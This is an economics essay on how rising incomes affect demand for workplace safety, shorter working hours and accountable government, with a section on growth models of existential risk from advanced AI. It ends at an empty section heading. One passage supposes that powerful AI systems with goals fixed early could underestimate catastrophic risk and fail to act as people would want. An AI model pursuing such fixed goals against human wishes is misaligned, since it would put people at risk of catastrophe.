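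Then incomes in the city triple. If the extra pay that workers want rises in proportion, the danger costs him $1.5 million a year, and he saves money by fitting the guards. If the income elasticity of that extra pay is only one half, the danger costs him about $866,000 and he leaves the machines as they are. Neither decision requires him to care about his workers. A worker can also go to the safer mill alone, whereas households had to wait for others to act on the smoke.

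For this to work, people have to know the risk, have other jobs to go to, and work for someone who needs them. An owner who has many applicants, or machines that could replace his workers, can ignore their demands. Diseases are a particular problem because a worker who can see the danger of an unguarded saw may not connect years of breathing dust with lung disease.

These conditions held only partly in nineteenth-century America. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, writes that some workers left jobs they thought too dangerous, and that risky employers may have had to pay more. But accidents were cheap for employers. Courts usually rejected a claim if the worker had accepted the risk, had been partly at fault, or had been hurt by a colleague's mistake. Surveys from about 1900 found that the families of only about half the workers killed on the job received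 any compensation, and the average payment was about half a year's wages.

High wages even made some American work more dangerous by encouraging employers to use less labour. Railways also economized on track and signals. In 1901, American railway workers died at almost three times the British rate. Coal mining was also deadlier in the United States, where mines produced more coal per worker. The death rate in American soft-coal mines rose by 40 per cent between the early 1890s and the early 1900s.

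### The value of a statistical life

The mill's workers together received $500,000 for taking a risk that killed one of them a year. That amount is the value of a statistical life, which economists define as what a group would pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the number of deaths it prevents. It isn't what anyone would accept for certain death. US agencies now use about $10 million, according to *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*. At that value, 100,000 people would each pay $100 for a safety measure expected to save one of them.

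A simple model shows why this value should rise with income. A person dies this year with a small probability m. If she lives, she consumes c and gets utility u(c), and if she dies she gets zero, so her expected utility is

(1−m)u(c)

Lowering m by a small amount Δm raises her expected utility by u(c)Δm. Giving up a small amount of consumption Δc lowers it by about u′(c)Δc, where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. (This ignores the factor 1−m, which is close to one.) The most she would pay is the amount at which the two are equal:

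value of a statistical life = Δc/Δm = u(c)/u′(c)

Now let u(c) = b − 1/c. This is the household example's consumption term with g = 2, plus a constant b that makes being alive worth something. Then u′(c) = 1/c², and the value of a statistical life is

(b − 1/c)c² = bc² − c

With b = 1, this value is 90 when consumption is 10 and 380 when consumption is 20. Doubling her consumption more than quadruples the value, which rises from 9 to 19 times her yearly consumption. She loses little by giving up a few purchases from a large budget, but she would lose everything she enjoys if she died.

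For any g above one, the value is bc^g − c/(g−1), and its income elasticity approaches g as she gets richer. If g is below one, the value eventually grows roughly in proportion to consumption. As in the household example, how fast the value rises with income depends heavily on g, which economists have to measure.

### What Americans earned for taking risks

In *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980* (2003), Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn measured the value of a statistical life at five dates. They matched men's wages in the census to the death rates in their industries, then estimated how much more an hour of work paid for each additional death per million hours, among men of similar age, education and background. If an hour paid $1 more, employers would pay $1 million more in wages for each additional death, so the value of a statistical life would be $1 million.

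| Year | Value of a statistical life, in millions of 1990 dollars |
|---|---|
| 1940 | 0.7–1.0 |
| 1950 | 1.1–1.8 |
| 1960 | 1.1–2.1 |
| 1970 | 2.8–4.9 |
| 1980 | 4.1–5.3 |

Compared with the growth of national income per person, these figures imply an income elasticity of 1.5 or 1.7, depending on the form of the equation. It rises to about 2 when Costa and Kahn adjust for the falling risk of death.

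Jobs became safer while the pay for each unit of risk rose at least fourfold, which is good evidence that demand for safety grew. If machines had become safer at no cost, workers would probably have cared less about the small risk that remained, and the pay for each unit of risk would have fallen. The studies of air pollution had no comparable price.

Higher incomes may not explain all of this growth in demand, because life after retirement also became longer and healthier, which gave young workers more to lose. The people who mind danger least tend to take the riskiest jobs, which makes wage-based estimates of the value placed on life too low. Leaving out nonfatal injuries makes them too high, by about 35 per cent in one check on the 1980 data. After Costa and Kahn allowed for similarities between workers in the same industry, most of their estimates for 1960 and 1970 were too imprecise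 to rule out zero.

The timing also fits this explanation poorly. In the industries studied, about 90 per cent of the fall in the death rate between 1940 and 1980 came before 1960, but most of the rise in the value of a statistical life came later. Employers may have made the cheapest improvements first, but their savings on wages would still have been small. At the 1940 value of a statistical life, the whole 40-year fall in risk was worth about 8 cents an hour in 1990 dollars to a worker, or roughly 2 per cent of a typical young man's wage.

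Other studies disagree about the elasticity. Costa and Kahn list several meta-analyses, most of which put it between 0.4 and 1.0. Viscusi and Masterman (2017) estimated 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and slightly above one elsewhere. Kniesner and colleagues (2010) found elasticities above one in wage data, and a study of Taiwan from 1982 to 1997 found 1.5 to 2.5.

If incomes triple, the value of a statistical life rises about 1.8-fold at an elasticity of 0.55 and 5.8-fold at 1.6. Costa and Kahn don't know why the elasticity estimates differ so much, but suspect that the studies select their samples differently. Studies that follow one country over time come closer to measuring the effect of growth, but their estimates also include the effects of everything else that changed. In Taiwan the estimated value rose almost tenfold between 1982 and 1992, far too fast for income growth alone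 to explain.

### Laws, machines and unions

Before 1940, new compensation laws probably did more than wages to make work safer. A federal law of 1908 made it harder for railways to defend themselves against claims, and the amount a worker's death cost them rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000. Between 1911 and 1921, 44 states passed workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for injuries without a court case. Large firms began to guard their machines, hire safety engineers and require hard hats. Aldrich dates the long decline in accidents to this change. The death rate in the steel industry fell by about two thirds between 1910–13 and 1937–39.

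The pattern across firms supports his explanation. Small companies paid almost the same insurance premium whatever their accident record, so they saved little by preventing accidents, and their safety improved less. But demand may still have been a cause, since unions and reformers campaigned for these laws. Many businesses also supported them because they wanted predictable costs and fewer labour disputes.

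Deaths at work in the United States fell mainly because industries became safer, rather than because fewer Americans worked in dangerous ones such as mining. Costa and Kahn separated the two effects and found that safety improvements within industries accounted for at least 82 per cent of the fall between 1940 and 1980. Similarly, Shapiro and Walker found that American factories became cleaner mainly by changing how they made things.

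Technology had a larger role, sometimes without any pressure from workers. Railways began to adopt automatic couplers and better freight brakes in the late 1880s because the equipment also made them more productive. Official statistics then showed how many men died coupling cars and working the brakes by hand, and in 1893 Congress made the equipment compulsory. Factories that switched to electric motors got rid of dangerous belts and shafts and gained better lighting. In coal mines, spreading rock dust over the coal dust helped prevent explosions.

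Unions gave workers another way to press for safety. One miner can't buy better ventilation for himself, and he may lose his job if he complains, but a union can demand it for the whole mine. Rosner and Markowitz (2020), in *A Short History of Occupational Safety and Health in the United States*, describe safety as an essential part of workers' struggles over hours and wages. Unions were strong in the 1940s and 1950s, when much of the improvement that Costa and Kahn measured took place.

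In 1970, Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to set and enforce national standards. President Johnson had failed to get a similar law passed in 1968, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The job safety law of 1970* (1981). Accidents may have done more than prosperity to win support for the 1970 law. Injuries per hour worked in manufacturing had risen by about a quarter during the 1960s as factories expanded and hired inexperienced workers.

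By the National Safety Council's figures, the workplace death rate fell by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1933 and 1970 and by 3.4 per cent a year over the next two decades. OSHA may have contributed to the faster decline, but office work was also growing. Studies of the agency disagree. One that Costa and Kahn cite found that health inspections increased firms' compliance, while another found an effect only for cotton dust. The evidence that regulation helped is stronger for coal mining, where death rates roughly halved within a few years of a 1969 law that gave federal inspectors much more power. Earlier state mining laws, from the early 1900s, had no measurable effect on deaths.

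Workers' demand for safety grew, but wages were only one way it reached employers, and probably not the most important. Much of the improvement came after laws made deaths more expensive for employers or unions made them harder to ignore.

### Growth models with catastrophic risk

If safety becomes more valuable as people get richer, a rich society might also do more to prevent disasters that could kill everyone. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) considers an economy in which some technologies save lives and others threaten them. Researchers can work on consumer goods or on safety. As people become richer, it can be best to shift research towards safety, even if consumption then grows more slowly. In some cases, the best rate of consumption growth falls to zero.

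The formula bc² − c shows how the choice changes with income. Suppose a new technology would raise everyone's consumption by 1 per cent but kill one person in 1,000. With b = 1 and consumption of 5, the gain is 0.05 per person and the loss of life is valued at 0.02, so people accept the technology. At a consumption of 20, the gain is 0.2 and the loss is 0.38, so people with the same tastes but higher incomes refuse it.

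In *Life and Growth*, Jones also points to health spending, which has risen as a share of GDP in every rich country with data. That fits his argument, although rising medical costs could have contributed too. His result depends on the value of life growing faster than consumption, and the elasticities below one contradict that.

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell apply the idea to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a survey of what advanced AI could mean for growth and survival, gives their formula for the risk at any moment as

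m = m̃C^ε x^β

Here C is consumption, x is the share of output that people keep rather than give up for safety, and m̃ sets the general level of danger. If ε = 1 and β = 2, doubling consumption doubles the risk, but lowering x from 0.9 to 0.64 brings it back to about where it was. A poor society gives up little output for safety, so its risk rises as it grows. A richer society gives up more, and its risk eventually falls. This pattern has been called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve.

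Long-term survival depends on this eventual fall in risk. At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. If the risk started at the same level but halved every century, the chance of surviving forever would be about 87 per cent.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) concludes that faster growth can make a catastrophe less likely overall, even if it raises the risk for a while. If society developed twice as fast and the risk halved every 50 years, the chance of survival would rise to about 93 per cent, because people would spend less time at each dangerous stage. This wouldn't follow if rapid change were itself the danger, for example if every new invention carried a one-off risk of disaster however long people took to reach it. An early version of the paper, by Aschenbrenner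 alone, also found that catastrophe becomes unavoidable if growth adds too much risk and safety research runs into diminishing returns too quickly.

### Who chooses safety in these models

Both results describe the best possible policy. In the later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that wealth raises a planner's willingness to pay for safety, where a planner is an imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole economy and counts the benefit to everyone in it. In reality, companies and governments make the decisions about dangerous technology, and they bear only part of the harm they might cause.

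Suppose a safety measure would cost $10 billion and lower the risk of death by one in 10,000 for each of a country's 100 million people. If a life is valued at $10 million, each person would gain $1,000 worth of safety for $100, so the planner would pay for it. A company with 1,000 owners would have to spend the same $10 billion to give them $1 million worth of safety in total. Making the owners ten times richer would hardly change their decision not to pay for it.

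A government could act as the planner by taxing or regulating the company, as governments did with workplace accidents. But those accidents were common enough to produce statistics, and people could see which industries were dangerous. There are no such statistics for a catastrophe that has never happened, so voters may not demand protection from it, however much they value their lives.

Rich countries make large sacrifices when a risk is visible. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*. The paper argues that spending 5 per cent of GDP a year could be justified if advanced AI had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone within two decades. This estimate of what people should be willing to pay doesn't show that any government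 will spend that much.

Competition can also keep governments from acting. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that countries may keep spending on weapons and dangerous technology, however much they consume, because they fear conquest. The forum post *Summary* gives another objection, from the philosopher David Thorstad, that the model ties risk to consumption, while the worst dangers more plausibly come from new technology. If so, a society could slow its consumption without becoming much safer.

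*The Economics of p(doom)* limits the optimistic result to economies where humans are still in charge and can coordinate. If the goals of powerful AI systems were fixed before anyone realized that rising consumption was dangerous, the systems might underestimate the risk and never take the measures that richer people would have wanted.

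## Shorter working hours since the nineteenth century

Free time, unlike clean air, has a price, because an employee who takes an hour off gives up an hour's pay. A higher wage makes leisure more expensive, but it also makes her better able to afford it. Although an hour off now costs more in lost pay, workers in rich countries work far fewer hours than workers did in the nineteenth century. They may have chosen shorter hours because they could afford them, or unions and laws may have brought them about.

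### Annual hours since 1870

Huberman and Minns (2007), in *The times they are not changin’*, compiled the average hours that a worker put in each year:

| Year | United States | Germany | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 3,096 | 3,284 | 3,168 | 2,755 |
| 1913 | 2,900 | 2,723 | 2,933 | 2,656 |
| 1929 | 2,316 | 2,128 | 2,198 | 2,257 |
| 1938 | 1,756 | 2,187 | 1,760 | 2,200 |
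| 1950 | 2,008 | 2,372 | 2,045 | 2,112 |
| 1973 | 1,942 | 1,808 | 1,849 | 1,919 |
| 2000 | 1,878 | 1,463 | 1,443 | 1,653 |

The American figure for 1870 amounts to about 60 hours a week, all year round. The numbers up to 1938 cover full-time production workers outside farming, while those from 1950 on include part-time workers, so the table overstates the fall in full-time hours.

Part of the reduction came from more holidays. Germans had 13 days off a year in 1870 and 42.5 in 2000, while Americans went from 4 to 20.

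Working hours fell unevenly. In Britain they hardly changed in the four decades before the First World War, then dropped by 15 per cent between 1913 and 1929. Unions had campaigned for an eight-hour day, and in 1919 the new International Labour Organization urged every country to adopt it.

*Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) estimates that average annual hours per worker worldwide fell from about 3,200 in 1800 to about 2,100 in 2025, with most of the decline between 1860 and 1980.

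### Rich and poor countries today

If people take part of their higher income as free time, those in rich countries should work less than those in poor ones. *How Do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, 2018) reports this pattern in household surveys from 49 countries. Adults, including those without jobs, worked on average 28.5 hours a week in the poorest third of countries and 19.0 in the richest third. About three quarters of the difference arose because fewer adults in rich countries had jobs, and the rest because those with jobs worked shorter weeks.

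People in poor countries seem to work long hours mainly because they earn little per hour, rather than because of their country's laws or customs. When Bick and colleagues accounted for each country's productivity, a worker's own wage still had most of its effect on hours. But in the richest countries, including the United States, well-paid people now work as long as badly paid ones or longer.

Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, use surveys from 160 countries and reach a different conclusion: people between 20 and 59 do not work less as their country develops. Teenagers and older people do, but Gethin and Saez attribute this to schools and public pensions. Once they account for those, national income no longer predicts how much either group works.

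The two studies agree fairly well on rich countries, so they disagree mainly about poor ones, where much of the work is on farms and is harder to measure. Bick and colleagues left out surveys that covered only part of the year, because farm work is seasonal, while Gethin and Saez wanted to cover as many countries as possible. NBER's *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025) reports Gethin and Saez's averages as 20 hours per adult in high-income countries, 26 in upper-middle-income countries and 23 in low-income ones.

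Their result for people in mid-life is also compatible with the shorter working week in the table. In the United States, people of that age, including those without jobs, averaged about 30 hours of work a week in 1900 and average about the same now. Men work fewer hours than they did, but many more women have paid jobs.

Fewer hours of paid work do not always mean more leisure. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Women Have Always Worked More Than Men*, American men's paid work has fallen by about 16 hours a week since 1900, but their paid work and housework combined have fallen by only about three. Women, meanwhile, shifted time from housework to paid jobs. A family can benefit a lot from this exchange without having much more free time.

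### Why a higher wage can shorten the working week

A pay rise has two opposite effects on the hours people want to work. The substitution effect encourages them to work longer, because each hour off means giving up more pay. The income effect encourages them to work less, because richer people can afford to give up some pay for more free time.

Suppose a worker's utility is

c^(1−g)/(1−g) − h^(1+1/t)/(1+1/t)

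The first term is the value of her consumption c, and g again measures how fast extra consumption loses value. The second is the burden of working h hours. A higher t means extra hours become tiresome more slowly, so she changes her hours more readily when the reward for them changes. She earns a wage w per hour and has no other income, so c = wh.

One more hour brings in w, and each extra dollar is worth c^(−g) to her. The hour also costs her h^(1/t) in tiredness and lost time. She stops adding hours when the gain equals the cost:

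w(wh)^(−g) = h^(1/t)

Solving for h gives

h = w^((1−g)/(g+1/t))

If g is one, the two effects cancel and she works the same hours at any wage. If g is above one, the income effect is stronger and she works less when her wage rises. With g = 2 and t = 0.5, her hours are proportional to w^(−1/4), so doubling the wage cuts her hours by about 16 per cent and raises her consumption by about 68 per cent.

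Boppart and Krusell (2016) show in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* that preferences of this kind could explain the long-run fall in working hours. Across 25 countries, hours per person fell by about 0.46 per cent a year between 1870 and 1998. Standard macroeconomic models assume constant hours, largely because American hours per person showed no net fall after the Second World War. Boppart and Krusell consider that period an exception. The average American worker's week still got shorter, and hours per person held steady only because a larger share of people had jobs.

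They prove which preferences allow consumption to grow and hours to shrink at constant rates. The worker's utility function above describes such preferences if g is greater than one. With g = 2 and t = 0.5, productivity growth of 2 per cent a year would lower hours by 0.5 per cent a year and raise consumption by 1.5 per cent.

The value of g needed for this conflicts with the surveys on nature. In the simplest model of a shared amenity, g is also the income elasticity of willingness to pay, which was 0.59 in those surveys. With g at 0.59 and t at 0.5, doubling the wage would lengthen the working week by about 12 per cent. Either people weigh time against money differently from how they weigh nature against money, or something besides their preferences shortened the week.

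The timing in Britain suggests the second. With g = 2 and t = 0.5, the formula produces the 15 per cent fall in working hours between 1913 and 1929 only if hourly wages rose by more than 90 per cent in those 16 years, and the country was at war for four of them. The formula also can't explain why hours had barely moved during the previous four decades of growth.

Andreescu and colleagues make a similar argument about the whole world, estimating that working hours fall by 0.15 per cent when productivity rises by 1 per cent. Hourly productivity rose about 24-fold between 1800 and 2025, but output per person rose only about 15-fold because people worked less. They call their estimate a "political" elasticity because they think people needed unions, labour parties and new laws to turn higher productivity into free time.

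One employee can't easily shorten her own week if the factory runs a ten-hour shift. She could look for a job with shorter hours and lower pay, much as some workers accept danger for higher pay, but there may be few such jobs. A union or a law can shorten the shift for everybody. Higher incomes may make workers want shorter shifts, which they then get through their union or their votes. In that case the income effect and politics are parts of the same explanation, but a researcher who fits a formula to wages and hours will attribute the whole reduction in hours to the income effect.

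### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years. He thought people would then need only three hours of work a day, or fifteen a week, and mostly to satisfy their habit of working.

With only a few years left, the working week is still far longer than the 15 hours Keynes predicted. Gethin and Saez say that he and today's AI enthusiasts are "entirely wrong" to expect development to shorten work. Boppart and Krusell write that he had the direction right but the size of the change badly wrong. British production workers had a 47-hour week in 1929. If it shrank by 0.46 per cent a year, it would reach 15 hours in about 2180.

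Keynes's 15-hour week would require a much stronger income effect than the one in the example. With g = 2 and t = 0.5, an eightfold rise in consumption goes with a 16-fold rise in the wage and a halving of hours, which would cut the 1929 week to about 24 hours. Cutting it to 15 would require a g of about 2.65, which means that the value of extra consumption falls very quickly as consumption rises.

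Keynes gave a reason why working hours might not keep falling as incomes rise. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel regardless of what their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they satisfy only by having more than others. He wrote that relative needs may be insatiable. Huberman and Minns found some support for this in records from before 1900, when unequal wages were associated with longer hours in the countries of recent European settlement. People there may have worked longer to keep up with richer neighbours, although unequal pay also rewards those who work longer to get ahead.

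He also expected people to share out the remaining work, and his essay introduced many readers to "technological unemployment", which happens when inventions save labour faster than people find new uses for it. He considered this a temporary problem. He assumed that people would be eight times better off "on the average", but an average can rise eightfold while most people gain nothing. A fifteen-hour week would be pleasant for people who shared in that income, but those whose hourly wage had not changed would be poor.

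### Why Americans work longer than Europeans

In 1950, Germans worked longer hours than Americans. By 2000, they worked 22 per cent less than Americans, although both countries had become much richer. Income alone can't explain why working hours changed so differently in the two countries.

The economist Edward Prescott argued that Europeans work less than Americans because high European taxes reduce what people gain from an extra hour of work. Huberman and Minns quote his claim that Americans work 50 per cent more than Germans, French and Italians, and that this was not so in the early 1970s. His gap is larger than the one in the table because he counted hours per person rather than per worker.

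The effect of a tax on working hours depends on what the government does with the money. Suppose the tax on an extra dollar of pay rises from 40 to 60 per cent, so workers keep 40 cents instead of 60. If the government gives the money back as pensions and other benefits, people are on average no poorer, and only the reward for working longer has fallen. Hours then vary as (1−τ)^(1/(g+1/t)), where τ is the tax rate. With g = 2 and t = 0.5, they fall by about 10 per cent. If the government wasted the money, the tax would act like a pay cut, and hours would rise by about 11 per cent.

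Even a tax increase that large would therefore explain less than half of the difference between German and American workers. It would explain the whole difference only if workers responded more strongly to changes in their after-tax pay.

Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote instead attributed most of the gap to unions and labour regulation. Gethin and Saez's evidence is closer to this view. High-tax countries have shorter hours, but *Global Working Hours*, the research paper behind their article, reports that the connection disappears after controlling for working-time rules and the share of workers in formal jobs. According to NBER, hours are about 20 per cent shorter in the countries with the strictest rules than in countries without any. But countries with high taxes tend to have strict rules too, and both may reflect voters who want a shorter week, so comparing countries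 can't fully separate these influences.

*Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, by Bick and his co-authors, gives a third answer for the broader difference in hours between rich and poor countries. Their model includes both taxes and income effects, and the income effects account for most of the fall in hours. Such a model can show that income effects are large enough to explain the fall, but not that unions and laws were unnecessary.

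Huberman and Minns object that Americans worked longer than Europeans long before the taxes or the unions in this debate existed. Americans already had fewer days off in 1870, and hours fell faster in Europe before 1913. Voting rights seem to have been one reason, since European countries extended the vote to many more men in those years, and hours fell more where a larger share of men could vote. Belgium, for instance, gave all men the vote in 1893 and then passed a series of laws that shortened the working week. Its production workers went from 66.5 hours a week in 1890 to 59.5 in 1913.

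In North America, most white men already had the vote, but they made less use of it to limit hours. Immigrants kept arriving who wanted to earn as much as they could, and employers set hours to suit these workers. The American steel industry shortened its week only in the 1920s, under political pressure and after immigration had mostly stopped. Huberman and Minns cite research by Robert Whaples which found that rising wages were the most important cause of the shorter American working week.

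### If automation lowers wages

The formula implies that if g is above one, workers whose wages fall will want to work longer to make up some of the lost income.

Suppose a woman works 40 hours a week at $25 an hour and earns $1,000. AI systems learn to do much of her job, and her hourly wage halves. With g = 2, t = 0.5 and no other income, she now wants to work almost 48 hours a week, for about $595. The economy may be richer, but the first of the four links fails because she hasn't received the income from growth.

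Other income changes this. Suppose she also receives an amount a each week, so that c = wh + a. At the lower wage, her choices would be:

| Other income per week | Hours she wants to work | Total income per week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | $595 |
| $207 | 40.0 | $707 |
| $500 | 31.6 | $895 |
| $1,000 | 22.2 | $1,277 |

The money could come from shares in the firms that use the AI systems, from a public fund or from taxes on those firms. With $1,000 a week she is richer than before and has almost 18 more free hours, even though her labour is worth half as much. If the same income goes to a few owners instead, they can take more leisure while everyone else tries to work longer.

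She may also be unable to find the hours she wants. Someone who loses her job and can't get another has plenty of time, but she would rather work at the going wage, so economists count her as unemployed rather than at leisure. Statistics on hours don't always distinguish the two. American production workers worked 24 per cent fewer hours in 1938 than in 1929, largely because the Depression had left employers with too little work. Their hours then rose 14 per cent by 1950.

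Automation could also make a shorter week harder to win through bargaining. The steelmakers gave way when replacements for their workers became scarce, and AI systems that could do the same jobs would add to the supply of replacements. Workers who still had the vote could press for a legal limit on hours, but a limit alone wouldn't help the woman whose wage had halved, because she would earn $400 a week if the law held her to 32 hours.

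### Shorter-week proposals tied to AI

Recent proposals try to avoid this by shortening the week without cutting pay. In June 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders argued that employers whose workers become more productive with AI should reduce their week to 32 hours rather than dismiss some of them. Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* (2025) also quotes the head of a software startup who said he had already done so because of AI, at the same pay. Sanders had introduced a bill for a 32-hour week the year before, but Axios thought it unlikely to get far in Congress.

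In April 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, also proposed a shorter working week. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*, its policy paper asks governments to encourage employers and unions to try a 32-hour week for a limited period, with no loss of pay or output. If the trial works, employees could keep the shorter week, save the hours as paid leave, or do some of each. OpenAI's web page for the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The company offered research grants of up to $100,000 and had received more than 400 responses by June.

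Trials of a four-day week began before the current interest in AI. World Economic Forum (2025) describes the usual terms as full pay for 80 per cent of the time, in return for the same output. Interest in the four-day week slowed after a series of trials in 2022 and 2023, but by 2025 more than 2.7 million British workers, almost 11 per cent, said they worked four days a week. Some of them may be part-timers on lower pay, and probably few work four days because of AI.

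Workers have to produce 25 per cent more per hour to match the output of a 40-hour week in 32 hours. If AI makes that possible, an employer can give everyone an extra day off each week, keep the 40-hour week and sell 25 per cent more, or dismiss a fifth of the staff. Either of the last two could earn him more, so he may choose the day off only if he struggles to hire, a union insists on it or the government pays him to. OpenAI's proposal relies on incentives and doesn't oblige any employer to take part.

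Its paper also proposes higher taxes on capital gains at the top, corporate income and returns from AI (Fortune, 2026), and dividends for citizens from growth driven by AI (The Next Web, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the paper a starting point rather than a prescription. The dividends could matter more than the four-day week if AI replaces many workers, since only people who still have an employer can get a shorter week at full pay.

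## States that live on oil rather than on their citizens' work

A small workforce can run an oil field, so a country can grow rich while most people's labour and taxes add little to its government's income. Some governments pay their citizens from oil wealth that most citizens did nothing to produce. Oil states are the closest historical case to an economy that barely needs ordinary people. They offer a test of the political route, because a government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes may have less reason to supply the clean air or safe jobs they want.

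### Bargaining over taxes

Oil can sell for far more than it costs to pump, and economists call the surplus a rent. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives on such rents. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) gives the usual definition, which comes from Hazem Beblawi. It requires that foreigners pay the rent, that the state receive it directly, and that only a few people help to produce it. By this definition, countries that export crops are not rentier states, because farming employs many people and the money goes mostly to private sellers.

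A ruler who lives on taxes has a reason to keep people productive even if he cares only about his revenue. Suppose halving the smoke in the invented city would prevent enough illness to raise household earnings by 3 per cent. The 100,000 households together earn $3 billion a year, so they would gain $90 million. A government that took 30 per cent of their earnings would collect another $27 million, which is more than the $25 million cost of the filters. A government that lived on oil and took only 3 per cent would collect another $2.7 million, so it would lose money by paying for the filters.

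Taxpayers can also bargain. Historians trace the demand for representation in early modern England and France to rulers' attempts to raise taxes. A government with oil can tax people lightly or not at all, so they may demand less from it. It can also spend the money on jobs and favours for possible opponents, discourage independent groups from forming, and hire more police. Ross adds that growth from oil may not bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy.

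Experts on the Middle East disagree about whether taxation leads people to demand representation. Ross quotes John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxation there had provoked revolts but not pressure for democracy. Laurie Brand, however, found that Jordanians pressed harder for representation in the 1980s, after foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad had fallen.

### Oil and democracy in 113 countries

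Ross tested the argument with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He used a democracy score from 0 to 10 and estimated how it depended on conditions five years earlier:

score = 0.253S − 0.0346O + 0.922 ln Y + other factors

S is the country's earlier score, O is its fuel exports as a percentage of GDP, and Y is its income per person. The other factors include the year, the Muslim share of the population and whether the country belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

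In this equation, oil lowers a country's democracy score but also raises income, which increases the score. Suppose a country of 20 million people with an average income of $1,720 begins to export $10 billion of oil a year, or $500 per person. Income rises to $2,220, which adds about 0.24 points to the score. Oil now makes up 22.5 per cent of GDP, which subtracts about 0.78 points. The score therefore falls by 0.54 points. If the country had started with an average income of $8,000, its score would have fallen by only 0.16 points.

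In a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait, Nigeria or Angola was in the mid-1990s, oil directly lowered the democracy score by about 1.5 points. Harbaugh and colleagues' estimates imply that a drop of that size would raise sulphur dioxide in city air by roughly 5 micrograms per cubic metre, about a tenth of the average reading. Even if both estimates are right, oil would worsen air quality only modestly by weakening democracy.

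As the definition of a rentier state would predict, minerals had a similar effect to oil, but food and other farm exports did not. When Ross allowed for the Arabian Peninsula's history, the effect of oil shrank by about 60 per cent but remained.

More seriously, a footnote reports that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when Ross used fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time. His main result could therefore reflect lasting differences between countries, such as colonial history, rather than oil.

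### Evidence from before and after nationalization

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this problem their main objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They assembled data going back to 1800 and looked at how democracy changed within each country as its resource income changed. Of the 53 countries that relied on resources, only eight tended to become less democratic as resource income rose. In 19, democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Their statistical models with fixed effects also showed no sign that resources harmed democracy.

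Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and objected to the comparison because many countries became more democratic after the 1970s, so an oil state could have made some progress and still have fallen behind. Since 1980, countries without much oil had moved to democracy at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per person a year, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500. Between 1940 and 1980, the rates above and below the $100 threshold had been almost the same.

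Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then took over the companies' local operations or renegotiated their contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that governments' share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. When they allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, it became negative, even with fixed effects.

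The size of the effect is much less certain. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an additional $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. They think this understates the effect on dictatorships, because the model also includes democracies, where oil may do no harm.

Later research mostly supports them. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), a review of the field, cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies that found oil has a robust negative effect on democracy. It also notes that no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. The evidence is strongest for the claim that oil helps dictatorships survive. Researchers disagree about whether it weakens democracies, partly because so few democracies have a lot of oil.

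### Whether taxpayers demand more

Even if oil helps dictators, low taxes may not be the main reason. In his 2001 study, Ross found that countries which raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic. But controlling for these taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 per cent, which leaves most of the effect to be explained by other causes, such as patronage or repression.

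Experiments have tested whether people watch tax money more closely than oil money. In Indonesia's Blora district, according to Ross's review, people did more to monitor officials after an experiment drew their attention to taxes, but not after it drew their attention to a windfall. In larger experiments in Ghana and Uganda, *Taxation without Representation?* (2017) reports, about half the participants signed petitions or gave money to have government spending scrutinized, but they were no more likely to do so for taxes than for oil or foreign aid. The later article, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes*, suggests this is because people don't much notice paying value-added tax and feel that all public money belongs to them.

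Evidence from Colombia bears more directly on whether people get the public goods they want. Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, found that towns improved schooling, health and water supply more when they gained property tax revenue than when they gained oil royalties. The extra tax came from official updates to property records and the extra royalties largely from changes in the world oil price, so neither depended much on how well the town was run. The result fits the argument about bargaining, although taxes may also work better because voters know how much money there is to spend.

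Oil money does pay for some services. In Brazil, towns with more oil revenue reported spending more on public goods, but much of the money went missing. Researchers estimate that at least 8 per cent of dictatorships' oil and gas rents ended up in personal accounts in foreign tax havens.

### Equatorial Guinea, Qatar and Norway

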